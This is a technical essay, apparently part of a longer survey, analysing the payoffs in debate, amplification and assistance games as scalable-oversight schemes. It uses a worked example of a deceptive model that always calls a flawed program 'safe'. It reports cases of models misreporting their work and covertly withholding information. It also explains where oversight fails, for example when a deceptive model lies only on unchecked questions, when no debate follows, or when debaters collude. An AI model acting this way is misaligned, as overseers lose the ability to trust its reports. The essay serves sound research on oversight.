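# Zero-sum and cooperative incentives in debate, amplification and assistance games

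## Shared payoffs, opposed payoffs and the deceptive model

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed debate, amplification and assistance games as ways to supervise an AI system on work that its human overseer cannot check unaided. Much later work on this problem, called scalable oversight, builds on them. In debate, two models argue before a human judge and each tries to beat the other. In amplification, a human splits a hard question into easier ones and gives these to copies of a model, which are assumed to share the human's goal. In an assistance game, a human and a machine have the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what it is. In 2026, a framework published at the AI conference AAAI described all three as ways for several agents to reach agreement.

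In debate, a debater gains when its opponent loses, while in an assistance game the machine gains when the human does. This difference matters most when the human cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Why the judge depends on the model's incentives

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by whether a human can perform or judge them. Humans can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper, and a machine can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for humans to perform but still possible for them to judge. For example, a person who can't steer an oddly built robot through a backflip by hand can still see whether it landed one. In a third kind of task, an answer may have flaws too subtle for a human to notice. A developer could train a second system to point out these flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed,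 and so may the criticisms of those.

As long as the overseer can check an answer, the model's motives hardly matter, just as a competent examiner rejects a bad proof whether or not the error was deliberate. When the overseer can't check, the model's answer is evidence only to the extent that the model would have answered differently had the facts been different, and that depends on what it gains from each answer. Employers have long had the same problem with employees, which economists call the principal–agent problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which introduced assistance games, cites "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B," a 1975 management article whose title summarizes the problem.

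Suppose a program has eight modules. With probability 1/2, exactly one is flawed, and it is equally likely to be any of the eight. Otherwise, all eight are sound. The judge has time to inspect one module, recognises any flaw in it, and approves the program unless it finds one. A model can detect and locate any flaw, but its payoff is higher when the program is approved, flawed or not, so it always labels the program "safe".

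Since the model says "safe" whether or not there is a flaw, its report tells the judge nothing, and the judge can do no better than pick a module at random. If the program has a flaw, seven picks in eight miss it. The probability that the judge approves a flawed program is therefore

1/2 × 7/8 = 7/16,

or about 44%. Approving everything unseen would give 1/2, so the inspection buys very little. The judge approves 15 programs in 16 on average, and 7 of those 15 approvals are mistakes. More inspection helps only in proportion to the labour: four modules bring wrong approvals down to 1/4, and even seven leave 1/16.

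An honest model would bring the figure to zero with a single inspection, because it would name the flawed module and the judge would look there. The judge has all the skill it needs and lacks only a pointer. (A judge could also reach zero by approving nothing, at the cost of throwing away every sound program. The rule of approving unless it finds a flaw excludes that, which is why the rate of wrong approvals is a fair single measure here.)

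### Games and their payoffs

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. Each player acts to increase its payoff, which in machine learning is the reward a model receives in training. When strategies involve chance, as the judge's random pick does, players compare average payoffs.

In a version of the program with only two modules, A and B, an adversary hides a flaw in one module and an inspector opens one. The inspector takes a point from the adversary if it finds the flaw and gives the adversary a point if it does not. The adversary's payoff comes first in each cell.

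| | Inspector opens A | Inspector opens B |
|---|---|---|
| Hider uses A | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| Hider uses B | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. A game whose payoffs add up to some other constant is equivalent. For example, Irving and colleagues call debate zero-sum although each debater maximises its probability of winning, and if there are no draws the two probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each makes them add up to 0 without changing what either debater should do.

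A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the player who lost the point would have done better by choosing the other module. But if both players choose by tossing a coin, they are in equilibrium, because each averages 0 and would still average 0 if it alone changed strategy.

The coin also secures the inspector an average of 0 against any hider, including one who is careless or has a purpose that the table leaves out. A strategy's guaranteed value is the payoff it secures whatever the other players do. Always opening A has a guaranteed value of −1, because the hider may use B. In the program with eight modules, picking at random finds an existing flaw with probability 1/8 wherever it sits, so the figure of 7/16 would hold even if the model had chosen the flaw's position. Irving and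 colleagues rely on the same kind of guarantee when they analyse a debate of two statements, in which the first speaker wins if there is some statement x for which the judge sides with them whatever reply y the opponent gives.

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same payoff, so each cell of the payoff table needs only one number. Suppose a human and a machine each choose to repair module A or module B, and a repair succeeds only if both work on it. Repairing A is worth 2 and repairing B is worth 1.

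| | Machine repairs A | Machine repairs B |
|---|---|---|
| Human repairs A | 2 | 0 |
| Human repairs B | 0 | 1 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium, and it gives them the highest possible payoff. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because if one player switched to A alone, the payoff would fall from 1 to 0. So a shared payoff removes the conflict between the players but can still leave them stuck in the worse equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute the best pair of strategies for a human and a robot that can coordinate perfectly beforehand, but they warn that a real machine would also have to cope with uncertainty about what the human will do.

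The guaranteed values in this table are much lower than the payoff at the good equilibrium. A human who picks A gets 2 if the machine also picks A and 0 if it picks B. The most the human can guarantee is an average of 2/3, by picking A with probability 1/3. The average is then 1/3 × 2 if the machine picks A and 2/3 × 1 if it picks B.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff equals the best payoff it can guarantee. A player that follows its equilibrium strategy can therefore be wrong about its opponent's motives and still get at least that payoff. This is not true of the repair game, where the players share payoffs. The equilibrium payoff there is 2, but the best guarantee is 2/3, and the strategy that yields 2 guarantees nothing. Any payoff above 2/3 depends on the machine having the payoff that the table assigns to it.

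The difference in payoffs does not show that debate is safe and assistance games are unsafe. The opposed players in a debate are the two debaters, so von Neumann's theorem protects a debater against its opponent but does not protect the judge. Whether the judge benefits depends on whether at least one debater plays to win and whether telling the truth is a good way to win.

Many interactions between an overseer and a model are general-sum games, in which the payoffs are neither fully opposed nor fully shared. The program with eight modules becomes one if the judge stops inspecting and only decides what to do with the model's report. The model's payoff is then its probability of approval, and the judge's payoff is its probability of deciding correctly. Payoffs are written with the model's first.

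| | Judge follows the report | Judge rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Model always says "safe" | 1, 1/2 | 0, 1/2 |
| Model reports truthfully | 1/2, 1 | 0, 1/2 |

The payoffs add up to 3/2 in the left column and 1/2 in the right because both players want sound programs to pass, but their interests conflict over flawed ones. The judge is always right in the lower left cell, where the model reports truthfully and the judge believes it. That cell is not an equilibrium, because a model that expects the judge to follow its report can raise its payoff from 1/2 to 1 by always reporting "safe". Both cells in the top row are equilibria, and in both the judge is right half the time, the same accuracy it could achieve without the model.

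### Assigned payoff and actual aim

These results hold for players that act to increase the payoffs in the table. The designer of a training protocol writes the table, and training adjusts a model until it scores well by it. This determines the assigned payoff (the reward the protocol gives the model) but not the model's actual aim (what the trained model pursues). Saying that a model wants or pursues something is shorthand for the direction of its behaviour, and takes no view on whether it has desires. Two models may earn the same reward throughout training, one because it pursues that reward and the other because it pursues something that happened to go along with it, and their records will look alike until the two goals require different actions.

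Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave little room for this second kind of model. They grant that value alignment resembles the principal–agent problem, but point out that employees come with desires of their own. In AI, they argue, misalignment comes entirely from the designer knowing something that the machine does not, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it into the machine. That is true of a planner that looks up a reward function and maximises it. It is a much bigger assumption about a neural network, because training shapes the network by rewarding its behaviour, and nobody writes down the aim it ends up with. Such a model may be more like an employee than they allowed.

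A wrongly chosen reward is a different fault. The same paper uses an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. It pursues exactly what its designers assigned, so the mistake is theirs. Researchers often call this outer misalignment, and use inner misalignment for a model whose aim differs from the reward it was given. Correcting the reward fixes the robot's behavior, but may have no effect on a model that was never pursuing the reward.

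A deceptive model has an actual aim that differs from the overseer's, and it misreports what it knows when that serves its aim. A model that overlooks the flaw and reports "safe" is merely mistaken. A model with a different aim is also not deceptive if accurate reports serve that aim best, and a good protocol might try to bring this about.

When a protocol assigns the model the overseer's own payoff, as an assistance game does, a deceptive model is one whose actual aim differs from that payoff. In debate, the assigned payoff is for winning, so a debater that lies to win is still pursuing it, and the protocol relies on the opponent to make lying a losing strategy. A debater's aim differs from its assigned payoff when it values something else more than winning, such as getting a flawed program approved. The model in the example has this kind of aim, since it seeks approval in every case, whatever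 reward a protocol attaches to its answers.

Developers find misreporting in current models. OpenAI dropped the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model showed more deception in these tests than its predecessor and at times failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Newer models do not always misbehave more. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the earlier GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the model before it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*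 (2026).

It is harder to say how much such findings reveal about a model's aim. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* describes an attempt by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, to measure scheming, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing another goal. The researchers used covert actions as a proxy, such as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. This proxy can catch a misreport without showing that a lasting aim caused it, since training may simply have rewarded reports that looked finished. The judge in the example hears "safe" and is wrong equally often whether the misreport comes from a habit or an aim, but the remedy differs. Better rewards could correct a habit that bad rewards produced, but if the model has a settled aim of its own, a protocol can at most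 limit how far the model achieves it.

One question about the three proposals is whether describing them all as ways of reaching agreement hides the difference in their payoffs. A judge who takes the model's "safe" at face value agrees with it whether or not there is a flaw, and that agreement doesn't show what the model gained. Another question is whether opposed or shared payoffs can reduce wrong approvals below 7/16 if a deceptive model's goal is still approval in every case.

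## Debate between two models with opposed payoffs

Debate adds a second model that gains whenever the first one loses. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner. The judge might follow an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater's payoff is its probability of winning.

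Suppose two debaters are asked where to go on holiday. The first answers Alaska and the second Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge would choose Bali after the opening answers but Alaska after the first reply, so the debate should run until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater also loses if it changes its answer halfway. If the first debater switches to Hawaii, it loses because Bali was still good enough to beat Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, though it would be odd in a conversation between people, who are supposed to learn from each other.

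The debaters may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage of the design, because neither debater then has to fool the judge, and two debaters who both know the truth can compete to support it better. In their own experiment and in the mathematical models of debate, however, the debaters take opposite sides, so one has to defend a falsehood.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Where the claim holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

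### An opponent for the eight modules

Suppose the model that always calls the eight-module program "safe" now faces an opponent that is equally good at finding flaws. The model's payoff is 1 if the judge approves the program and 0 otherwise, and the opponent's payoff is the reverse. The opponent names one module, and the judge uses the single inspection on it.

When the program has a flaw, the opponent names the flawed module and the judge rejects the program. When the program is sound, the opponent still gains from a rejection, so it may claim that some module is flawed anyway. The judge opens that module, finds nothing wrong and approves the program. The rate of wrong approvals falls from 7/16 to 0, and the judge rejects no sound programs.

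This works even if the opponent is dishonest. The opponent is as biased towards rejection as the model is towards approval, and it makes false accusations against sound programs. These do no harm because the opponent can get a rejection only by pointing to something the judge can check.

If the opponent names the right module with probability q, the judge wrongly approves a program when there is a flaw and the opponent misses it, which happens with probability

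1/2 × (1 − q) = (1 − q)/2.

An opponent that is right half the time reduces the judge's error to 1/4, the same as inspecting four modules at random. In general, an opponent that is right with probability q reduces the error as much as 8q random inspections. At q = 1/8 the error is 7/16, the same as with one random inspection, and at lower q the judge would do better to ignore the opponent and pick a module at random.

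The zero also depends on the judge recognising a sound module as sound, and an opponent makes the judge's worst mistake matter more than the average one. Suppose all eight modules are sound, and the judge accepts seven but always takes the eighth for flawed because it is written strangely. A judge who picks a module at random rejects such a program one time in eight. If an opponent picks, the judge rejects it every time, because the opponent always names the strange module.

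### What honest play guarantees

Let v be the guaranteed value of honest play, which in a debate is a probability of winning:

v = minimum, over all opposing strategies, of Pr(the honest debater wins).

If v is the honest debater's minimum probability of winning across all opponent strategies, a dishonest opponent wins with probability at most 1 − v, since the payoffs add up to 1. The minimum covers every strategy, so this bound holds whatever the opponent's aim.

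This protects the judge if one debater plays honestly, but it doesn't explain why a debater that only wants to win would do so. For that, suppose the game is symmetric, so that each debater averages 1/2 at equilibrium, and suppose v is above 1/2. By von Neumann's theorem, an equilibrium strategy has to secure at least 1/2 against every opponent, including an honest one. A debater that lies in a fraction p of debates, and otherwise argues as well as its honest opponent, gets at most

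(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × (1 − v) = 1/2 − p(v − 1/2).

This win rate is below 1/2 for any p above zero. With v = 0.9, a debater that lies a quarter of the time wins 40% of its debates against an honest opponent. So lying is never part of an equilibrium, as long as honest play has a guaranteed value above 1/2.

The judge benefits only if at least one debater plays to win. If both aim to get flawed programs approved, neither will point out the flaws. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because they had no prior definition of honesty to reward, and the debaters could collude on lies that sound consistent. They also suggest giving both debaters the same network weights, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other can't refute. Sharing weights evens out their strength, but it also means that if one debater has an aim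 other than winning, the other probably has it too.

A real model must also be able to compute the honest strategy, and training must be able to find it. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent training from settling on this strategy. Both debaters learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. A debater that has forgotten how to expose lies may still tell the truth, but it no longer has the guaranteed value, because that guarantee applies to a strategy that includes refuting lies.

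Finally, the judge has to be right about the small dispute at the end. A debate can reduce a long proof to one inference, but if the judge gets that inference wrong, v may be low for the truthful side.

The guarantee also applies only when the model faces an opponent. In the 2018 proposal, debates are needed for training, but afterwards the model can simply give its answer without a debate. A model trained to win debates may keep answering as if one were about to follow, but a deceptive model that can tell when no debate will follow faces no penalty for lying. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the opponent in place after training. No human takes part in these later debates, and the user trusts the first model's output unless the second model objects.

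### The test with handwritten digits

In 2018, Irving and colleagues measured something close to v in a toy game based on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two debaters saw the full image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, three each. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't misreport them. The judge then decided which claimed digit better fitted the six pixels.

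The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, and they tried 10,000 continuations before each move. For each image, the researchers ran the game with each of the nine wrong digits as the lie, and counted the liar as the winner if any of the nine lies succeeded.

The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels. With debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

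Much of this gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. A fairer comparison with the judge working alone, who had to choose among all ten digits, is a version where the liar won whenever the judge named any wrong digit. In that version, the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the honest player also had to move first, it won only 51.0% of games with four pixels, barely better than the judge did with random pixels.

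The judge's mistakes also changed. With random pixels they had no obvious pattern, but in debate the dishonest player exploited a particular weakness in the judge, succeeding mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as when a 5 passed for an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player couldn't show a black spot where an 8 would have had ink.

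The experiment shows that honest arguments can have an advantage over dishonest ones when the judge is weak. It doesn't test whether training makes debaters honest, because the debaters had fixed roles and did not learn. Later debates between language models are a better test of the proposal.

### One path through a tree of claims

Irving and colleagues also asked what a debate could settle if both sides played perfectly. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one model gives it a proposed solution, it can settle those in NP, which includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If two opposed debaters take turns for a polynomial number of moves, it can settle every problem in PSPACE,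 the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include perfect play in turn-limited Go.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. It has to give a count for each half of the range, and because the two counts must add up to 26, at least one is false. It might claim 15 below 50, which is correct, and 11 from 50 to 99, where there are 10. The opponent challenges the count for the upper half. The first debater then has to split that range, and again at least one of its counts is false. After a few more rounds, the dispute might be about the single number 91, which the first debater has to call prime. The judge can show that this is false by dividing 91 by 7 to get 13.

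Every round halves the range, so a range of about a billion numbers takes 30 rounds. The judge does some additions and tests one number. The full justification for the count is a tree with a billion leaves, but the judge sees only one path through it.

The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path because an opponent chose it. If the first debater chose which half to examine, it would always pick one that it had counted correctly. If the judge tossed a coin instead, a debater that kept its error in one half each time would be caught only if all 30 tosses went against it, a chance of about one in a billion. An opponent that knows where the error is and gains by exposing it will always lead the judge to it.

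The connection between games and memory long predates debate as a safety proposal. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998), a survey of the field, starts from a theorem by Chandra and colleagues. If two players with unlimited computing power argue before a polynomial-time referee, one for "yes" and the other for "no", the referee can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Irving and colleagues call their use of such results an analogy. They don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE, but the theorem suggests that a weak judge need not be what limits the debaters.

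### Is opposition needed?

Computer scientists have studied other ways for a weak judge to question powerful machines, which they call provers. Gutoski (2010) compares the main ones in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*. In the table, the judge runs in polynomial time and may toss coins, and the provers have unlimited computing power. EXP is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and NEXP is the class whose solutions it can check in exponential time. PSPACE is contained in EXP, which is contained in NEXP.

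| Provers | What they gain from | What the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| One prover | The judge accepting | PSPACE |
| Several provers who can't communicate | The judge accepting, for all of them | NEXP |
| Two competing provers, all messages public | One from acceptance, the other from rejection | PSPACE |
| Two competing provers, private messages, one question each | One from acceptance, the other from rejection | PSPACE |
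| Two competing provers, private messages, many rounds | One from acceptance, the other from rejection | EXP |

Researchers call the setup with isolated provers MIP and the setup with competing provers refereed games. Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that refereed games with private messages can decide every problem in EXP, and that those in which the referee asks each prover a single question can decide every problem in PSPACE.

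On this evidence, opposed payoffs don't seem to offer a special advantage. A single prover already lets the judge decide any problem in PSPACE, the same class that a public debate allows. Provers who share a payoff do best, provided that the judge can question them separately. These provers all want to be believed whether or not the claim is true, so sharing a payoff with each other is very different from sharing the judge's aim.

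A judge can also use payments to encourage honest answers. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017) describes earlier research by Chen and colleagues in which several provers cooperate to maximise their total payment. If the judge sets the payments so that the truth earns the most, the provers' shared payoff gives them a reason to report it, and the judge can settle problems at least as hard as those in NEXP.

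The case for opposition is much stronger when the judge is a person. The proof for a single prover requires the exact rules of the judge's computation, and nobody can write these down for human judgement. We can only ask a person questions and see their answers, so the person is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem equating single-prover proofs with PSPACE is false once a computation may consult such a black box. Competing provers can still help a judge check these computations efficiently, because the opponent only has to lead the judge to one disputed step, which the judge can settle without explaining how.

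### How much work the debaters and the judge must do

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address the possibility that an honest debater might need astronomically more computation to expose a lie than its opponent needed to invent it. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed "doubly efficient" protocols, in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes and the judge needs far less, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

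The definition sets two thresholds, c above 1/2 and s below it. If the claim is true, an honest defender must convince the judge with probability at least c against every possible opponent. If the claim is false, an honest opponent must keep the probability that the judge accepts it to at most s, whatever the defender does. Honest play therefore has a guaranteed value of c for the defender of a true claim and 1 − s for the opponent of a false one.

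In the simplest protocol, one debater writes out every step of a task, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, but the number of questions a human has to answer stays constant as T grows. To check a long contract, a person would read a few sentences instead of the whole document.

Human judges disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for judges whose answers vary. Suppose a model is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. The model has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 3/4. If the opponent objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and the model wins the dispute if close to three quarters of them agree.

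This version works well only if small errors in individual judgements have a limited effect on the result. If they can change it by at most K times their own size, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². For a fixed K, that number doesn't depend on the task's length, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling a single objection takes about 20 million judgements. This isn't a practical estimate, because researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in proofs like this, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones.

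The doubly efficient protocols cover only work that a patient human could in principle check by reading all of it. They also assume that the honest debater can predict human judgements accurately, and that those judgements are right on the whole. Debate reduces the inspection of all eight modules to the inspection of one, but this helps only if a human can tell a flawed module from a sound one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the judge's effort in bits. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits that the judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Suppose that a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the address of a gate that is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂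 s bits, and then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. That makes

log₂ s + 3

bits in total. They prove that the problems which a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, for a question n bits long, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE.

They say the judge needs only about 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. That is a little optimistic, because 20 is log₂ of a million, which is roughly the minimum for any problem where every bit of the question can matter. The upper limit depends on the circuit and is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion. Even 43 bits is very little to read. The eight-module example has the same structure. The opponent needs three bits to name one module of eight and 20 to name one of a million, but the judge makes only one inspection in either case.

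Feigenbaum's survey describes an older result in which a referee who tosses coins can settle any problem in PSPACE after reading a fixed number of bits of the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that randomness can't bring the total number of bits read much below log₂ n, but their total includes bits read from the question, which the older result doesn't count. The older result also requires the players to write their moves in a special code that spreads any error around, which is hard to imagine for arguments meant for a human reader.

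The 2026 bounds again assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the bounds hold for debaters with realistic computing power, and this may matter more than the number of bits. An address is useful only if the opponent knows which gate is wrong. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 PSPACE result needs an opponent that can find the flaw in an argument on its own, which can be much harder than producing the argument.

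The worst case is a claim that is true only if all n of its parts are true. If one part is false and the opponent can't tell which, it can only pick at random, so it finds the flaw with probability 1/n. "All eight modules are sound" is such a claim, so q is 1/8 and wrong approvals are back at 7/16. Li and colleagues prove that a checker who can only ask for judgements on individual parts, and has no other clue, needs a number of questions proportional to n.

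Their own protocol makes a debater lose if its argument depends too heavily on any single part. A debater can still argue that most published papers support a claim, for example by saying that two thirds do. If most papers don't in fact support it, at least a quarter of the papers the debater counted as support are flawed or misreported. An opponent that doesn't know where the flaws are can then pick one of those papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of exposing an error. Honest play is therefore each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. But the rule would also make an honest debater lose when it defends a sound program module by module, unless the rule allows arguments as fragile as "all eight modules are sound".

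## Amplification by helpers assumed to share the overseer's aim

In amplification, a human splits a hard question among copies of a model and combines their answers, with no opponent involved. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed repeating this process to train models for work that no single person could do or judge, such as designing a transit system or managing the security of a large computer network.

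### One round of training

Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time. A human can see what one shuffle does and wants to know where the card in position 5 will be after 12 shuffles. The current model can answer questions about 6 shuffles. So the human asks one copy of the model where the card in position 5 goes after 6 shuffles, and the copy answers 41. The human then asks another copy where a card in position 41 goes after 6 shuffles, and it answers 17, which the human gives as the final answer.

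The model then trains on this and many similar questions and answers until it can answer questions about 12 shuffles directly. In the next round, the human can use two questions about 12 shuffles to answer one about 24. Producing an answer as a team is called amplification, and training the model to give the team's answer by itself is called distillation.

At first the model answers at random, so the human ignores it and answers the easiest questions alone. The model learns to copy those answers, and the human can then use it to help with slightly harder questions. The finished model does not keep the human's way of splitting questions, because it answers each one directly and may use a different method to reach the answer.

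A program could compute the right answer to a question about card positions. A human comparing two transit designs might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. The human then has to decide how much a cheaper line is worth if it runs late more often, and no outside measure settles that. Christiano and colleagues want the model to learn such value judgements from the way the human combines the answers.

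Because human time is expensive, they also train a second model to imitate how the human chooses sub-questions and gives the final answer. This second model produces the answers that the main model learns from, most of which no person ever sees. The human still works through a smaller number of questions to keep the second model up to date.

### Where the shared aim comes in

Christiano and colleagues compare the team to a human organisation and argue that copies of a model are easier to coordinate than employees: "We don't need to manage incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences." They reason that training gives every copy the single job of solving the problem in front of it.

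Training rewards a copy for matching the team's answer to the same question. The copies don't compete, since none gains when another fails. But amplification isn't strictly a common-payoff game, because the reward is for accurate imitation rather than for the human ending up with the truth. The aim that the copies supposedly share with the human is an assumption about what a model trained this way will actually pursue.

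The argument for the assumption is an induction. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, calls the first model A[0] and its successors A[1], A[2] and so on. A[0] learns by imitating a human. If A[0] is aligned with the human, then the human working with many copies of A[0] should be aligned too. If that team is aligned, then A[1], which learns only to reproduce the team's behaviour, should also be aligned. The same two steps lead from A[1] to A[2] and to each later model.

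Both steps could fail. The summary lists them as conditions that developers don't yet have methods to meet. It adds a third condition, that at least some people can extend their abilities without limit by delegating to assistants. The second step could fail if training produces a model that imitates the team well but has an aim of its own. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, complains that earlier comparisons of such proposals concentrated on outer alignment and neglected inner alignment, which concerns this kind of failure.

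A model must also do more than behave well to count as "aligned". A weak model may do no harm only because it can't, and its stronger successor won't have that limitation. For the induction to work, each model must also give honest help when its answers are training a more capable one, and must pass on this disposition. The risk of failure accumulates over rounds. If each round preserves alignment with probability 0.999, a hundred rounds preserve it with probability 0.90 and a thousand with probability 0.37. Smaller steps make each new model easier for the old one to check, but they require more rounds.

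In the comments on the summary, one reader accepts the argument for imitation but not for rewards. If the first model is useless and every human gets two helpers, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans, which is 1,023 after ten rounds. Such a group may be slow or mistaken, but all its members are human, whereas a model trained to maximise the team's approval may find answers that win approval without being good. The objection matters because Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but expected many important applications to involve learning a reward from the team and training the model to maximise it.

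### What one deceptive round does

If the first copy in the card example lies and says 40 instead of 41, the second copy truthfully reports where a card in position 40 goes, the human passes that on, and the next model trains on a wrong answer. Nothing in the exchange looks odd. The new model may have no aim of its own, but it will repeat the lie because it has learned to imitate a team whose answers were false. The false answers could therefore persist after a developer removes the deceptive model.

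The danger is greater in the 2018 procedure because the models are one network that keeps training. Its answers, averaged over its recent versions, help produce the answers it is next trained to match. If a lie reaches the team's answer, training treats it as correct.

Training corrects errors mainly through questions that the human can answer without help. If the human can inspect a module, "Is module 3 sound?" is one such question. When training includes it, the human's own finding becomes the correct answer, and a model that calls a flawed module "safe" is penalized. The error remains if training never includes the question. A deceptive model that can tell which questions the human will answer unaided can also lie only on the others.

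Checking answers for contradictions also gives some protection. In the experiments, the program that stood in for the human returned a question mark when the sub-answers were inconsistent. This catches careless errors, but several copies of one network can easily give the same deceptive answer.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computational tasks. They used a hand-written program instead of a human to split questions into smaller ones, and counted how often they had to consult it during training.

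| Task | Example of a question | Consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after a fixed rearrangement has run k times? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable that depends on other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which of several trees contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |
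| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that fit a pattern? | 10,000 |

The researchers started each task at a small size, usually 8 items, and increased it, up to 64 items, whenever the model could predict at least 85% of the answers. For comparison, they trained the same kind of model directly on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than direct training, although each question took about twice as much computation. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed far fewer examples of how to split the questions, which matters if a person has to supply them.

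In 2018 it was doubtful that a model could learn from a target that moves as it improves, with no outside measure of success, and the experiments showed that it can on these tasks. They did not test the assumption that helpers share the overseer's aim, because the models started from random weights and trained only to match the team, and nobody planted a helper with a reason to lie. The program also received the simplest facts, such as what a single shuffle does, directly and without error. Christiano and colleagues say the results give no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real tasks. Christiano and Amodei, announcing the work for OpenAI, expected later versions to include feedback from humans.

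Researchers still use the idea of having a model learn from its own solutions to smaller problems. *RLSR* (2025), on reinforcement learning from rewards that a model gives itself, cites the 2018 proposal and LADDER, a 2025 method by Simonds and Yoshiyama in which a model improves itself by recursively breaking problems into smaller ones. This line of work develops amplification's capability, which is what the 2018 experiments tested. If a model supplies its own rewards, there is no human answer to correct a misreport, so more depends on what the model is actually pursuing.

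### Checking some of the answers

In the eight-module program, the judge can ask eight copies to check one module each and approve the program if all eight approve their modules. If the copies share the judge's aim and report honestly, the rate of wrong approvals is zero and the judge doesn't have to inspect anything. Debate also reached zero but needed one inspection.

If the copies all want the program approved, flawed or not, all eight say "safe" every time. The judge can check k of their answers by opening k modules at random, and approves a flawed program with probability

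(1 − k/8)/2.

A judge with no helpers has the same error rate, which is 7/16 with one check and falls below 5% only with all eight. Splitting the question divides the work among copies, but the copies give the judge no information.

A judge will usually be unsure whether the copies are deceptive. If they are deceptive with probability p, and honest copies make no mistakes, the rate of wrong approvals after k random checks is p(1 − k/8)/2. To keep that rate below 5%, p must be below 10% with no checks and below about 11.4% with one, so one random check hardly reduces how much the judge needs to trust the copies.

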